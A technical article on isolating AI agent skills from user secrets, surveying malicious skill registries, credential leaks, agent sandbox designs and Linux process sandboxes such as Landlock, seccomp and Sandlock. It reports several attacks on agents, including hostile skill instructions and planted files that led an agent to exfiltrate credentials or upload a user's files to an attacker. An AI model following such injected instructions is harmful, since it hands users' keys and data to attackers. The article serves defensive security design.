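# Isolating Agent Skills from the User Interface and Secrets: Process, Container and WebAssembly Sandboxes

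## What a skill can reach when it shares the agent's authority

An AI agent is a language model that can act on a user's behalf by reading files, running commands and calling online services. The model only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the agent harness, gives it context, runs its tool calls (the actions specified in that text) and returns the results. Users extend agents by installing skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts or binaries. The person who installs a skill usually did not write it. Public registries offer tens of thousands of skills, for tasks ranging from editing presentations to trading cryptocurrency.

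Isolating a skill means running its code where it can do its job but cannot reach the user's other files, stored passwords and keys, or the screen where the user approves actions. A trust domain is a set of code and data that share the same authority, so compromising one part compromises all of it. The blast radius of a component is everything an attacker can read, change or trigger after compromising it. On many installations, the skill, the harness and the user's keys are in one trust domain, so the blast radius of a ten-line script is the whole user account.

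### From a text file to a running program

Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it. A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which has a short header followed by instructions in plain prose. The header gives the skill's name and describes when to use it. A skill for PDF files might tell the agent to run a bundled script, extract.py, on whatever document the user supplies.

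A skill loads in three steps. At startup, the harness copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. When a request comes in, the model compares it with the descriptions and, if one looks relevant, reads the full SKILL.md into its context. The agent then opens further files or runs a script only if the instructions call for it. This saves space in the context, but it also means that the model normally sees only a script's output, not its source code.

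The harness starts the script much as it would any other command. Desktop operating systems attach most permissions to user accounts rather than individual programs, so the new process inherits its parent's account. It usually also inherits the parent's environment variables, which are named values that programs often use to pass keys. The PDF script can therefore open the user's cloud credentials and the SSH keys used to log in to other machines, and send them anywhere the network reaches. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the older term ambient authority for this arrangement, in which the skill has the privileges of its host process without anyone having approved its use of a particular credential.

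Li and colleagues describe the gap using sets. Let *A* be all the actions open to the agent (file operations, network calls, new processes) and *Dᵢ* the actions that skill *i* declares. The user reads *Dᵢ* but grants *A*. Every installed skill can therefore also take the actions in *A* \ *Dᵢ*, because the standard does not require a harness to restrict a skill to the actions it declares. An optional header field lets an author list the tools a skill may use; Claude Code applies it, while Anthropic's Agent SDK ignores it. The user's approval also still applies if the author, or someone who has taken over the author's account, later changes the instructions.

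A skill can do harm without containing a script. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It typically hides in a web page or an email, and defenders try to keep such data separate from real instructions. That separation helps little with a skill, because the file consists of instructions that the agent loads to follow. A hostile SKILL.md can contain an instruction to read a key file with the agent's own tools, so the harness is also part of the security problem.

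### What investigators found on ClawHub

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, became very popular in early 2026, and its public skill registry, ClawHub, grew with it. At first, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there. The security company Koi audited the entire registry at the start of February and reported in *ClawHavoc* (2026) that 341 of its 2,857 skills were malicious, and that 335 of those appeared to belong to a single campaign. An update two weeks later raised the count of malicious skills to 824, by which time the registry had more than 10,700 skills.

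Later counts found a much smaller share. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, ran an analyser over 66,157 ClawHub skills, test-ran the 2,473 it flagged, and confirmed 627 as malicious by manual review. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, published the registry's own automated verdicts on 67,453 skills, which classed 206 as malicious and another 25,504 as "suspicious". An early audit, *ClawdPwned*, lists 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, examined two other registries and counted a skill only if its behaviour in a test environment and a manual review both pointed to abuse.

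| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Audit, with researchers validating each finding |
| Koi, 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 | under 8% | Continued scanning |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% | "Likely malicious" in an audit against a list of known risks |
| Zhao and colleagues, 20 April | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% | Code analysis, test runs, manual review |
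| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% | Automated registry verdict |
| Liu and colleagues, January, other registries | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Observed behaviour and manual review |

Timing explains part of the spread. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, lists seven accounts that uploaded 386 malicious skills on 31 January alone. A snapshot from the day before or from after the cleanup would look quite different. The registry also grew more than twentyfold by spring, while the big campaign did not keep pace. Two publisher accounts produced 88% of the 627 skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed as malicious.

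The totals also depend on what is counted. Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's history, including removed ones, and attributes 677 to the most prolific account. Zhao and colleagues attribute 354 skills to the same account, which is also the number in Antiy's timeline for 31 January. The larger figure probably includes several versions of the same skill. *Technical Report* (2026) counts each skill once, however many versions exist. Its researchers confirmed 76 by hand and say they lacked the time to review everything their detectors flagged.

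Estimates of how many skills are malicious differ most when scanner alarms are counted as confirmed findings. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) reports that ClawHub's signals label more than 30% of its skills suspicious or malicious, and Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, cite 46.8%. When they compared 2,887 flagged cases with the GitHub projects they came from, only 15 of those cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious, though this method works only where a surrounding project exists. Scanners also miss skills that may need review. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, had two reviewers label a sample of skills without seeing the scanner results, and the registry's three scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills the reviewers thought needed a closer look.

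The fairest estimate seems to be that around 1% of skills on ClawHub were confirmed malicious by spring, after a much higher share in February. This is a lower bound, since reviewers mostly looked only at skills a detector had already flagged. Malicious skills can't be identified by their abilities alone, because legitimate skills also need to run shell commands and access the network. Xiong and Zhang found signs of shell commands in 58% of the skills they could read, and signs of network access in 57%.

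The malicious skills mostly sought data that a user account can read. The main payload in the February campaign took saved passwords, browser data, chat sessions, SSH keys, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Koi also found a supposed weather tool that read OpenClaw's configuration file, where users keep the keys to their paid AI services, and sent it to an outside address.

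Much of this campaign did not depend on the skill's own code. The documentation told users to install a "prerequisite" that was actually the malware. A sandbox around the skill does not protect someone who runs the installer in their own terminal. It could help in the variant that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research group, saw in May, where the agent runs the installer itself. ClawHub was scanning submissions by then, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills available for download. One got through because its file was too large for the scanners to process. Another, without needing malware, steered the agent's financial advice towards links that earned its publisher a commission. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

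### Careless skills and printed secrets

Most skills that leak credentials do so by accident. Chen and colleagues drew a stratified random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 listed on 12 February 2026 on SkillsMP, a marketplace separate from ClawHub. They searched the skills' instructions and code for credentials and for places where a secret might escape, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate under Claude Code in a container with fake credentials, which carried a marker unique to that skill so that any leak could be traced. They tested each skill three times on an ordinary request and three times on content with a planted prompt injection. Three reviewers examined the 1,427 skills that had shown suspicious behaviour and judged 907 benign, 437 careless and 83 malicious.

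The sample contained 520 leaking skills (3.1%), with 1,708 separate issues. The careless skills account for 1,371 of the issues, and 1,007 of those (73.5%) are exposed output, mostly leftover debugging lines that print a token or a password. Such a line does little damage on a developer's own machine, but a harness captures what a script prints and places it in the model's context, which is how the model gets the script's results. The secret is then part of the conversation, where a later question or a prompt injection can extract it. One skill for Google Workspace printed both tokens that give access to the user's account.

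Of the 437 careless skills, 237 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs but leaked a credential when the content contained a prompt injection. The study's headline figure, that 89.6% of affected skills leak during normal execution, must therefore include runs with hostile content. The 3.1% figure is probably too low, because the study traced secrets through code only in Python and JavaScript, and only within single functions.

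Inspecting only the instructions or only the code would have missed the leak in 76.3% of the affected skills, where reviewers could see it only by reading both together. After the developers of 107 skills removed credentials written directly into the code, the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories.

A sandbox alone would not have stopped these skills from printing the token, because many of them needed it to work and the harness returned their output as designed. Preventing the leak requires keeping the secret out of the skill entirely, which is the purpose of a credential broker.

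### Isolation as an option

Tools for confining untrusted code are old and widely available, but agent skills often run without them. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes reference lists of software risks, includes weak isolation in its list for agent skills and rates it high in severity on all platforms. Its entry, *AST06 — Weak Isolation*, last updated in March 2026, says that skills run in the same security context as the agent, with full access to files, shell and network, because sandboxing is "either unavailable, optional, or disabled by default". The entry's example is OpenClaw, whose documentation says that tools in the main session run on the host. OpenClaw supports container isolation, but users must configure it explicitly, and OWASP asserts, without giving a figure, that most never do. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attack techniques, also found that OpenClaw's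 third-party skills run with the agent's full privileges.

The entry recommends the opposite default: a container unless the user deliberately chooses otherwise, a separate process space for each skill, and authentication on the agent's local control interface, which is itself a target.

Li and colleagues point out that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox when a developer uses it through Anthropic's API but with the user's full local privileges in the company's Claude Code. Claude Code has since added modes that restrict file and network access, but users must turn them on. Even then, neither the user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a given sandbox is tight enough, because a skill need not state what it requires.

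### Least privilege and its precedents

A skill that shares the agent's authority violates the principle of least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, that every program should run with only the privileges its job requires, to limit the damage from an accident or error. Privilege separation applies this principle inside a single program. The developer splits the program into parts and gives the least authority to the part most exposed to attack.

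The classic case is OpenSSH, the standard software for logging in to remote machines, whose server needs administrator rights but must also parse messages from people who have not logged in. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes the solution. An unprivileged process, confined to an empty directory, handles network traffic. A smaller monitor process keeps the administrator rights and the server's private key, and accepts a short list of requests, such as checking a password or signing a message. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process gains only the ability to make those requests. The design would have contained earlier OpenSSH vulnerabilities, including some that were unknown when the developers wrote it.

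Browser extensions are closer to skills because strangers write them and users install them casually. In *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (2010), Adam Barth and colleagues reviewed 25 popular Firefox extensions, all of which ran with the browser's full privileges, and found that only three needed them. Their design, which Google Chrome adopted, splits an extension into up to three parts. The first interacts with web pages and can do little except send messages to the second, which holds the extension's declared permissions and never handles a page directly. An optional third part contains any code with full access to the user's machine. The design was meant to protect users from bugs in honest extensions. A malicious extension can still abuse every permission the user grants it, so the split protects against hostile skills only to the extent that their permissions are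 narrow.

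## How the work is divided among separate trust domains

Privilege separation for skills needs four parts, each in its own trust domain. A skill runner executes the skill's code. An interface receives the user's instructions and approvals. A credential broker stores secrets and attaches them to approved requests, so the requesting code never receives them. A supervisor relays every message between the other parts and checks it against a policy. This separation protects the user only if each part also lacks access to certain resources.

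| Part | Holds | Must never hold |
|---|---|---|
| Skill runner | The skill's code, the input for one job, a folder for the output | Secrets, the user's other files, any network route around the supervisor |
| Interface | The user's orders and decisions, and the screen that shows them | Passwords and keys for online services; skill code, including web pages from a skill that can run scripts |
| Credential broker | Keys and tokens, and a list of the requests each one may serve | Skill code; the power to approve a request on its own |
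| Supervisor | The policy, the identity of each runner, the log | Skill code; the secrets themselves, if a separate broker can keep them |

Products often merge some of these parts. A supervisor that also stores the keys is simpler to build, but a bug in its message handling then exposes the keys. Merged or separate, the supervisor and the broker belong to the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Both should be small, and neither should rely on a language model for its decisions, because text in a hostile message could change the model's output.

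### A calendar summary, step by step

Take a skill that reads the user's calendar through an online service and writes a summary of the week into a folder called Reports.

1. The user types the order into the interface, which passes it to the harness. The model selects the calendar skill and outputs a call to run its script.
2. The harness sends this call to the supervisor, which looks up the skill's permissions: read events from one calendar, write to one folder. If the user has not yet decided on them, the interface displays the request. The wording comes from the permission itself and not from the skill.
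3. The supervisor starts a runner containing the script, the dates and the Reports folder. The runner has no inherited environment variables, and its only network route is a channel to the supervisor.
4. The script sends a request for the week's events over that channel, without a token. The supervisor checks the address, the type of request and the calendar, then forwards the request to the broker.
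5. The broker adds the user's access token, calls the calendar service and returns the events without the token.
6. The script writes the summary and prints a line to report that it has finished. The supervisor logs the run and shuts the runner down. The harness adds the printed line to the model's context.

A malicious script can do harm through the resources it can access directly, the actions the broker will perform for it, and what other programs and people later do with its files.

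| | Skill shares the agent's authority | Skill has its own runner |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Every file the user can open, including SSH keys, browser data and the calendar token; any internet address | Its own code, the dates, the events it fetches, the Reports folder |
| Use of the calendar account | Anything the token allows, from any machine, until the token expires or the user revokes it | Reading events from one calendar, for as long as the run lasts |
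| Effects through files | Changes to startup files, other skills and the agent's own instructions | Text or programs planted in Reports, for the agent or the user to open later |

The division removes most direct access, but how much it limits use of the account depends on how precise the policy is. A rule that permits reading "the calendar" covers ten years of appointments, although the job needs one week. If the rule also permits creating events, the script can send data out by inviting a stranger to a meeting and putting the data in the description.

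A rule that checks only the destination is weaker still, because the script could log in to an attacker's account at the same service. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such a failure in Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work. A file planted in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox had to allow connections to Anthropic's address because Cowork depends on them.

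The output folder can be a security risk even when the skill isn't malicious. Strangers can send calendar invitations, so the script may copy a prompt injection from an event title into the summary. If the agent has access to email when it reads that summary the next day, it could become a confused deputy, a program induced to use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The runner's isolation can't prevent this, because the file has already left the runner with the user's permission.

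### Where the agent loop can sit

The agent loop is the part of the harness that repeatedly calls the model and runs its tool calls. It constantly handles untrusted text, which is a reason to confine it. But it also has to answer the user and start the runners, which is easier from outside the sandbox. Anthropic has used different arrangements in three products.

Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a container on the company's servers. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files, users and network but shares the host's kernel. Each session gets a fresh file system. Because no code runs on the user's machine, the agent can't damage the user's files, but it also can't work on them in place. The main risks are to Anthropic's servers and to other customers, so the preparation before launch was mostly ordinary server security.

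Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the developer's own computer. It can run commands in a process sandbox, an ordinary process that the operating system restricts by policy. Sandboxed commands can read files and can write inside the project folder, but have no network access by default. Developers saw 84% fewer permission prompts with the sandbox. The agent's loop runs outside the sandbox, in a more privileged process that decides for each command whether to sandbox it. Anthropic acknowledges that an injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox. Even a sandboxed skill script may be able to read files containing secret keys elsewhere on the disk, and then only the network block keeps their contents on the machine.

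Anthropic built Cowork for people who can't be expected to judge a shell command, so it relies less on their approval. Cowork runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, which can access only the folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords. The virtual machine gets a token with reduced permissions for that session, which can be revoked without affecting the user's login.

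At first, Cowork's agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine. No process outside it could grant exceptions, so a successful prompt injection could not turn the sandbox off. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable, and there was no working agent to explain what had gone wrong. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine, so Claude can still answer and help with repairs when the virtual machine crashes.

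Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the agent's code can reach. That seems right for a skill's script. But the loop now processes the script's output on the user's desktop, outside the virtual machine, so a security bug in the loop could do more damage than before.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. These are programs on the user's computer that offer tools to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Inside the virtual machine they were hard to audit and tended to break after updates, and some needed to work with programs on the host, such as databases. They now run like any other software the user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow. Because a skill's script runs inside the virtual machine in Cowork and a local MCP server runs outside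 it, two extensions that do the same job can differ greatly in how much damage they can do if something goes wrong.

Even inside the virtual machine, a malicious script can reach everything in the folder the user has shared. Cowork can limit the damage by making a folder read-only, or by allowing changes but not deletions. The virtual machine also hides activity from the security software that companies install on employees' computers. As a workaround, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but it concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

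### OpenShell: the whole agent in the sandbox

OpenShell, NVIDIA's runtime for agents, runs an agent's loop, tools and skills together inside the sandbox. According to *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), the user deals only with the gateway, which creates agents, accepts policies and credentials, and relays queries and answers. The gateway starts a supervisor for each agent. The supervisor checks outgoing requests against the policy, inserts credentials, opens the real network connections and passes the data along.

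Inside the sandbox, the agent runs under a small unprivileged program called the broker, which intercepts the agent's attempts to open network connections and forwards them to the supervisor. The broker also restricts which files the agent can reach. Despite the broker's name, OpenShell's supervisor does the work of a credential broker. The compute driver puts the sandbox and the supervisor in separate environments, such as two containers, and blocks every network route out of the sandbox except the channel to the supervisor. An agent that defeats the broker therefore still has to go through the supervisor to reach the network.

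The supervisor's position seems to have changed during 2026. NVIDIA's May documentation, *How OpenShell Works*, places it inside every sandbox workload, where it launches the agent. NVIDIA also states that OpenShell enforces policy outside the agent process, beyond the influence of the model's output. Both can be true because two processes can share a container. But an attacker who gained full control of that container might reach the supervisor and its credentials. Running the agent and supervisor in separate environments adds another boundary between the attacker and those credentials.

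Abdollahi and colleagues strengthen that boundary with Airlock, a prototype that runs the agent and the supervisor in separate virtual machines, which the processor isolates from each other and from the host. The design assumes that the attacker already controls the agent's virtual machine, including its kernel. Even then, the supervisor enforces the policy on files and network requests, and the agent cannot read the stored credentials. Airlock cannot check the purpose of a permitted action, so if the policy allows the calendar skill to send email, the supervisor will not stop it from sending the wrong email.

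### One sandbox per skill, per session or per trust level

Putting the whole agent in one sandbox protects the host and the credentials better than it protects skills from one another. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested four personal agents, including OpenClaw and NemoClaw. NemoClaw is a ready-made setup that runs an agent inside OpenShell (NVIDIA, *Architecture Details*). The researchers allowed up to three attempts at each attack and used an operating-system monitor to check whether it worked.

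An attacker sending chat messages to plain OpenClaw was able to steal stored credentials, list environment variables and overwrite the agent's core files. NemoClaw blocked these attacks. In another test, the researchers installed a malicious skill that tried to read another skill's private log file. The skill was able to read the file in NemoClaw, OpenClaw and Nanobot, a minimal agent. The test did not apply to the fourth agent, IronClaw.

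A separate sandbox for each skill would close that route, but it means starting more sandboxes, and the supervisor must relay any data passed between skills. If a sandbox survives between runs, the skill can also keep data from earlier jobs, so the calendar example uses a fresh runner each time.

With one sandbox per session, the skills in a conversation can exchange files directly, and the sandbox starts only once. But each skill gains the permissions of all the others. Suppose the calendar skill may read private events but cannot publish them, while a second skill may post to a public website but cannot read private data. If they share a sandbox and the supervisor cannot tell their requests apart, either skill can read the events and post them online.

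Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, discuss a third option, in which the sandbox depends on how far the user trusts the skill. They propose four levels:

- The agent sees only the skill's name and description.
- The agent loads the skill's written instructions.
- The skill can act, but each action needs approval or runs in a tight sandbox.
- The skill acts without individual approvals, within preset limits and under monitoring.

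An untrusted skill starts with only its name and description visible. It can gain more freedom by behaving well over several supervised runs, but a single violation reduces that freedom again.

If all the skills at a level share one sandbox, their permissions are combined again. Good behaviour is also weak evidence of good intentions, since an author can wait until a skill is promoted and then release a harmful update. A promotion should therefore apply only to the exact version whose behaviour justified it. Giving each skill from a public registry its own sandbox seems the safest default. Sharing is easier to justify when the skills have the same author and need the same permissions.

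### Why a code sandbox does not contain the instructions

None of these sandboxes confines the text of SKILL.md, because it goes into the model's context, not the runner. Pirch and colleagues stress that an agent does not execute a skill as it would a program. The skill describes how to reach a goal and the model chooses the tools, so the same skill can lead to different actions in different conversations.

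A hostile SKILL.md can therefore still get the harness to read a key file, even if the runner tightly confines the script. Jiang and colleagues point out that loading a skill's instructions without permission to act gives real isolation only if the harness blocks tool use while the agent reads the instructions, or sends tool calls through a separate approval channel. Otherwise they can trigger actions through the agent's normal loop.

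Models can't be relied on to refuse such instructions when they look like part of the job. During an internal security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with one that sent the user's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came through the user rather than a skill, but the steps in a SKILL.md have similar authority.

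One remedy is to apply the skill's permissions to the harness's tool calls as soon as SKILL.md enters the context. The harness cannot trace a call to the sentence that led to it, so the limits would have to cover every later call in the same context. After loading the calendar skill, the agent could no longer edit a spreadsheet or send an email in that conversation. This would be safe but irritating, and users would probably turn the limits off.

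Pirch and colleagues suggest running each skill in a fresh model context, with only the data it needs and a narrow set of permissions. All four of their agents instead kept the results of successive tools in one shared context, where the output of one tool could influence the use of the next.

### A separate model instance for each extension

Wu, Roesner and colleagues built a similar system in *IsolateGPT* (2024), before the skill format existed. Its extensions, called "apps", each combined a written description with a connection to a service. Every app ran in its own process, called a spoke, with its own model instance and memory. A central hub took the user's query, chose the apps and passed on data with the user's permission. Apps could exchange messages only through the hub, in formats declared in advance. Ordinary code, not a model, carried the messages, and the user could approve each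 exchange or set a lasting permission.

The researchers compared IsolateGPT with a system that had the same features but loaded all apps into one shared context, using GPT-4 for both. They ran 1,598 attacks, 1,054 from an existing benchmark and 544 new attempts to steal data stored in the system. On the shared system, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. On IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission request, always with a warning. The test did not include users' answers, so the attack success rate on IsolateGPT would be between zero and 7.6%, depending on how many requests users approved.

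Isolation did not make the answers less accurate on the benchmark tasks that used apps. It added less than 30% to the response time for about three-quarters of the queries, but the delay grew with the number of apps. Queries that used several apps averaged 65 seconds instead of 30, and the two longest, with ten or more apps, took 127 seconds instead of 58. In a sample of the queries, the cost was about 1.85 times as high. The prototype started every spoke from scratch, so a finished product could probably do better.

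Later work found a gap in IsolateGPT. In one IsolateGPT demonstration, a malicious ride-hailing app tried to add $10 to a rival app's fare, but failed because its instructions stayed in its own spoke. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) made the attack work in the same scenario by putting the instructions in the app's output. The hub's model read that output without any prior check and then reported an inflated fare for the rival. In another attack, the malicious app's description told the hub to leave out the rival, and the hub did so. Wu and colleagues had assumed that someone vets descriptions before an app reaches the store, which is hard to assume for skills after the ClawHub campaign.

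In response, Li, Mallick and colleagues built ACE, which plans the task before any text from an app reaches the planner. A model turns the user's query into a short program with placeholders such as "load document" and "summarise text". A separate step matches installed apps to each placeholder, judging every app independently so that one app's description cannot exclude another app. The system then checks where the plan would send private data and runs each app in isolation. ACE blocked the new attacks and every attack in the benchmark used for IsolateGPT.

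It's hard to say how much better this is than a strict supervisor on an ordinary agent. Rashidi's review of 39 papers, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs with permission systems on a shared benchmark.

ACE's approach also fits some skills badly. A calendar script can easily fill a placeholder in a plan. But many people install skills because SKILL.md explains how to do a job the model would otherwise do poorly, and a planner that never reads the file cannot use that advice. The text of those skills has to enter some model's context, and the practical protection is to limit what the tools available there can do.

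## Process sandboxes: restricting a program through the operating system

The simplest way to build a skill runner is to start the script as a separate process. The kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices, gives every process its own memory, so a faulty script can't overwrite the harness's data. But the new process runs under the user's account, so the script can still open the user's SSH keys.

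Even memory protection is incomplete. Operating systems have debugging functions that let one process read the memory of another process belonging to the same user, unless the system restricts them. A hostile script could use these functions to take a token from the running harness without opening a file.

A separate account for each skill would close most of these routes, but starting a program under another account normally requires administrator rights. In a process sandbox, a program instead gives up rights it already has, which any user may do. The restrictions must cover files, network connections and contact with other processes, and take effect before the skill's first instruction runs. The launcher must also clear the environment variables, because the kernel can't stop a process from reading values already in its own memory.

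### Four mechanisms

Programs open files and network connections by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel. Seccomp, Landlock and bubblewrap restrict what these calls can do on Linux, and Seatbelt does so on macOS.

| Mechanism | What it restricts | When it acts | What a refused program gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp | System calls, by number and simple arguments | At the start of every system call | An error, or immediate termination |
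| Landlock | Files by path, connections by port | When the program opens a file or connects | An error, usually "permission denied" |
| Bubblewrap | Which files and networks exist for the program | At launch | "No such file", or an unreachable network |
| Seatbelt | Operations, by type and target | At each operation | "Operation not permitted" |

A seccomp filter is a small program that runs inside the kernel. It can check a system call's number and the values passed directly with it, but it can't follow a pointer, which gives only the memory address of the real value. File names and network addresses are passed by pointer, so a filter can block a program from opening files altogether but not from opening one particular file. System call filtering is meant to reduce the amount of kernel code a program can reach, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*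 states that it "isn't a sandbox".

Landlock can distinguish between files. A program gives the kernel a list of rules, each allowing certain actions on a folder or port, and applies the list to itself. The program can add restrictions later but never remove any, and every process it starts inherits them (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026), so a script can't escape them by launching a shell.

Landlock has gaps that matter for skills. The kernel checks a path when the program opens the file, so a file that was already open when the rules took effect stays usable. Network rules specify ports, not hosts, so a rule that allows port 443 allows connections to almost every website. Landlock also can't yet restrict some file operations, including reading a file's size and changing its permissions, so a script that can't read a private key could still make the key readable to other accounts on the machine.

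Bubblewrap avoids that problem by hiding the key from the script. According to its manual, Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, the tool starts with an empty file system held in memory, to which the launcher adds chosen folders, either read-only or writable. Other options give the program a separate network, clear its environment variables and load a seccomp filter. Bubblewrap does not provide a finished policy, and the README that Debian distributes with it stresses that the level of protection depends entirely on the arguments the launcher passes.

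Programs could escape bubblewrap through the terminal, which launchers had thought harmless. A program could insert characters into the input of the terminal from which the user had started it, and the shell outside the sandbox would run them as commands. This exposed anyone who launched a sandboxed program from a terminal without further precautions. Bubblewrap gained an option that disconnects the program from the terminal. Alternatively, a seccomp filter can block the system call that inserts the characters. Modern Linux systems also reserve this call for administrators by default.

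On macOS, the launcher passes a Seatbelt profile to the sandbox-exec command. The profile specifies which operations the program may perform, such as reading a file or opening a connection, and on which targets. Apple has long marked the command as deprecated, but Claude Code's sandbox still relies on it. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes the underlying runtime, which restricts file access with bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. On both systems, the runtime sends network traffic through a proxy that checks the domain name, and connections to outside hosts fail if they bypass the proxy.

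### Sandlock, from fork to execution

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux tool that combines Landlock and seccomp for the short commands that agents run. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, the company that publishes the tool. The kernel enforces every rule that Sandlock can settle before the skill starts. A supervisor process handles decisions that depend on values known only at run time. If neither can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the operation. This supervisor makes decisions about individual system calls, a narrower job than the supervisor has in the calendar example.

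The tool's README, *sandlock-cli 0.8.3* on docs.rs, gives the order of the steps:

1. Sandlock forks, which means that it creates a child process as a copy of itself. The child is still running Sandlock's code.
2. The child sets a flag that stops it from gaining rights by launching a privileged program such as sudo.
3. The child applies the Landlock rules for files, ports and contact with processes outside the sandbox.
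4. The child installs the seccomp filter, which blocks some calls outright and marks others for the supervisor. It sends the parent a handle for receiving the marked calls.
5. The child waits while the parent starts the supervisor. No skill code can run before the supervisor is ready.
6. The child closes any files it inherited, except the standard channels for input, output and errors.
7. The child executes the skill's command, which replaces Sandlock's code in that process. The restrictions stay.

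The fixed rules cover folders, TCP ports (TCP carries most web traffic) and forbidden system calls. The supervisor decides on connections to particular hosts, because Landlock can't tell hosts apart. The supervisor looks up each permitted host name once, at the start, and keeps the resulting address for the whole run, so someone who controls the domain can't redirect an approved name to another machine halfway through. It can also check the method and path of a web request, but for encrypted traffic this works only if the skill trusts a certificate that the user or Sandlock provides.

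Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and by default refuses to start on older kernels. Salaün recommends that ordinary applications instead apply whatever restrictions the kernel supports and keep running. That makes sense for a developer guarding against bugs in their own program. With a stranger's skill, silently dropping rules is dangerous because the user installed the skill assuming the rules would be enforced.

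### The race between checking and using

A supervisor can follow pointers, which a seccomp filter can't, but the memory it reads may change before the kernel uses it. Suppose the calendar script has two threads, which run in parallel and share the same memory. One thread tries to connect to an approved address. The kernel pauses that thread while the supervisor reads the address from memory, approves it and tells the kernel to continue. The kernel then reads the address from memory again, but by then the other thread may have replaced it with an attacker's.

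Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Because of it, the Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* says that developers must not use the notification mechanism to make security decisions. A supervisor may let a call continue only if another mechanism would still block it if its arguments changed. Salaün raises a similar objection to sandboxes that enforce their rules from an ordinary process.

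Sandlock's supervisor always makes network connections itself instead of letting the script's original call continue. It copies the address once and checks the copy. It then duplicates the script's socket, the object that represents the script's end of the connection, and connects the duplicate using the checked copy. The kernel never rereads the script's memory, so changing the address after it is copied has no effect. The supervisor also confirms that the paused thread still exists. If the thread had ended, the system could have given its number to an unrelated process, and the supervisor would read that process's memory by mistake.

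This method doesn't work when a script launches another command, because the new program has to replace the script's own process. An application that embeds Sandlock may need to inspect the command's arguments, for instance to cut off the network once installation ends and testing begins. In that case, the supervisor first freezes every thread and process that could alter the arguments, then reads them. If it can't freeze them all, it blocks the launch.

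Landlock still handles file paths, checking the file that the kernel is actually about to open. The manual's warning is still relevant. Sandlock avoids the race that the manual describes, but its network rules depend on about 7,000 lines of ordinary code being correct, whereas a Landlock port rule depends only on the kernel.

### A policy for the calendar skill

Suppose the user is called Ana and the credential broker receives calendar requests through port 8750 on her own machine. With Sandlock's command-line options, a policy for the skill could look like this:

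```
sandlock run --clean-env \
  -r /usr -r /lib -r /lib64 \
  -r /home/ana/skills/calendar \
  -w /home/ana/Reports \
  --net-allow 127.0.0.1:8750 \
  -m 256M -P 10 -t 60 \
  -- python3 /home/ana/skills/calendar/week.py 2026-12-07
```

The first line clears the environment variables. The `-r` options let the script read the system's programs and libraries and its own folder, and `-w` lets it write to Reports. The script may connect to only one port, on Ana's own machine. The next line caps memory at 256 megabytes, the number of processes at 10 and the running time at 60 seconds. The last line is the command to run.

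When the script requests the week's events, it first tries to connect to port 8750. The seccomp filter matches the call and the kernel pauses the script. The supervisor copies the address, finds it in the policy, connects through the duplicated socket and reports success. The script can now send its request, though it has never had the calendar token.

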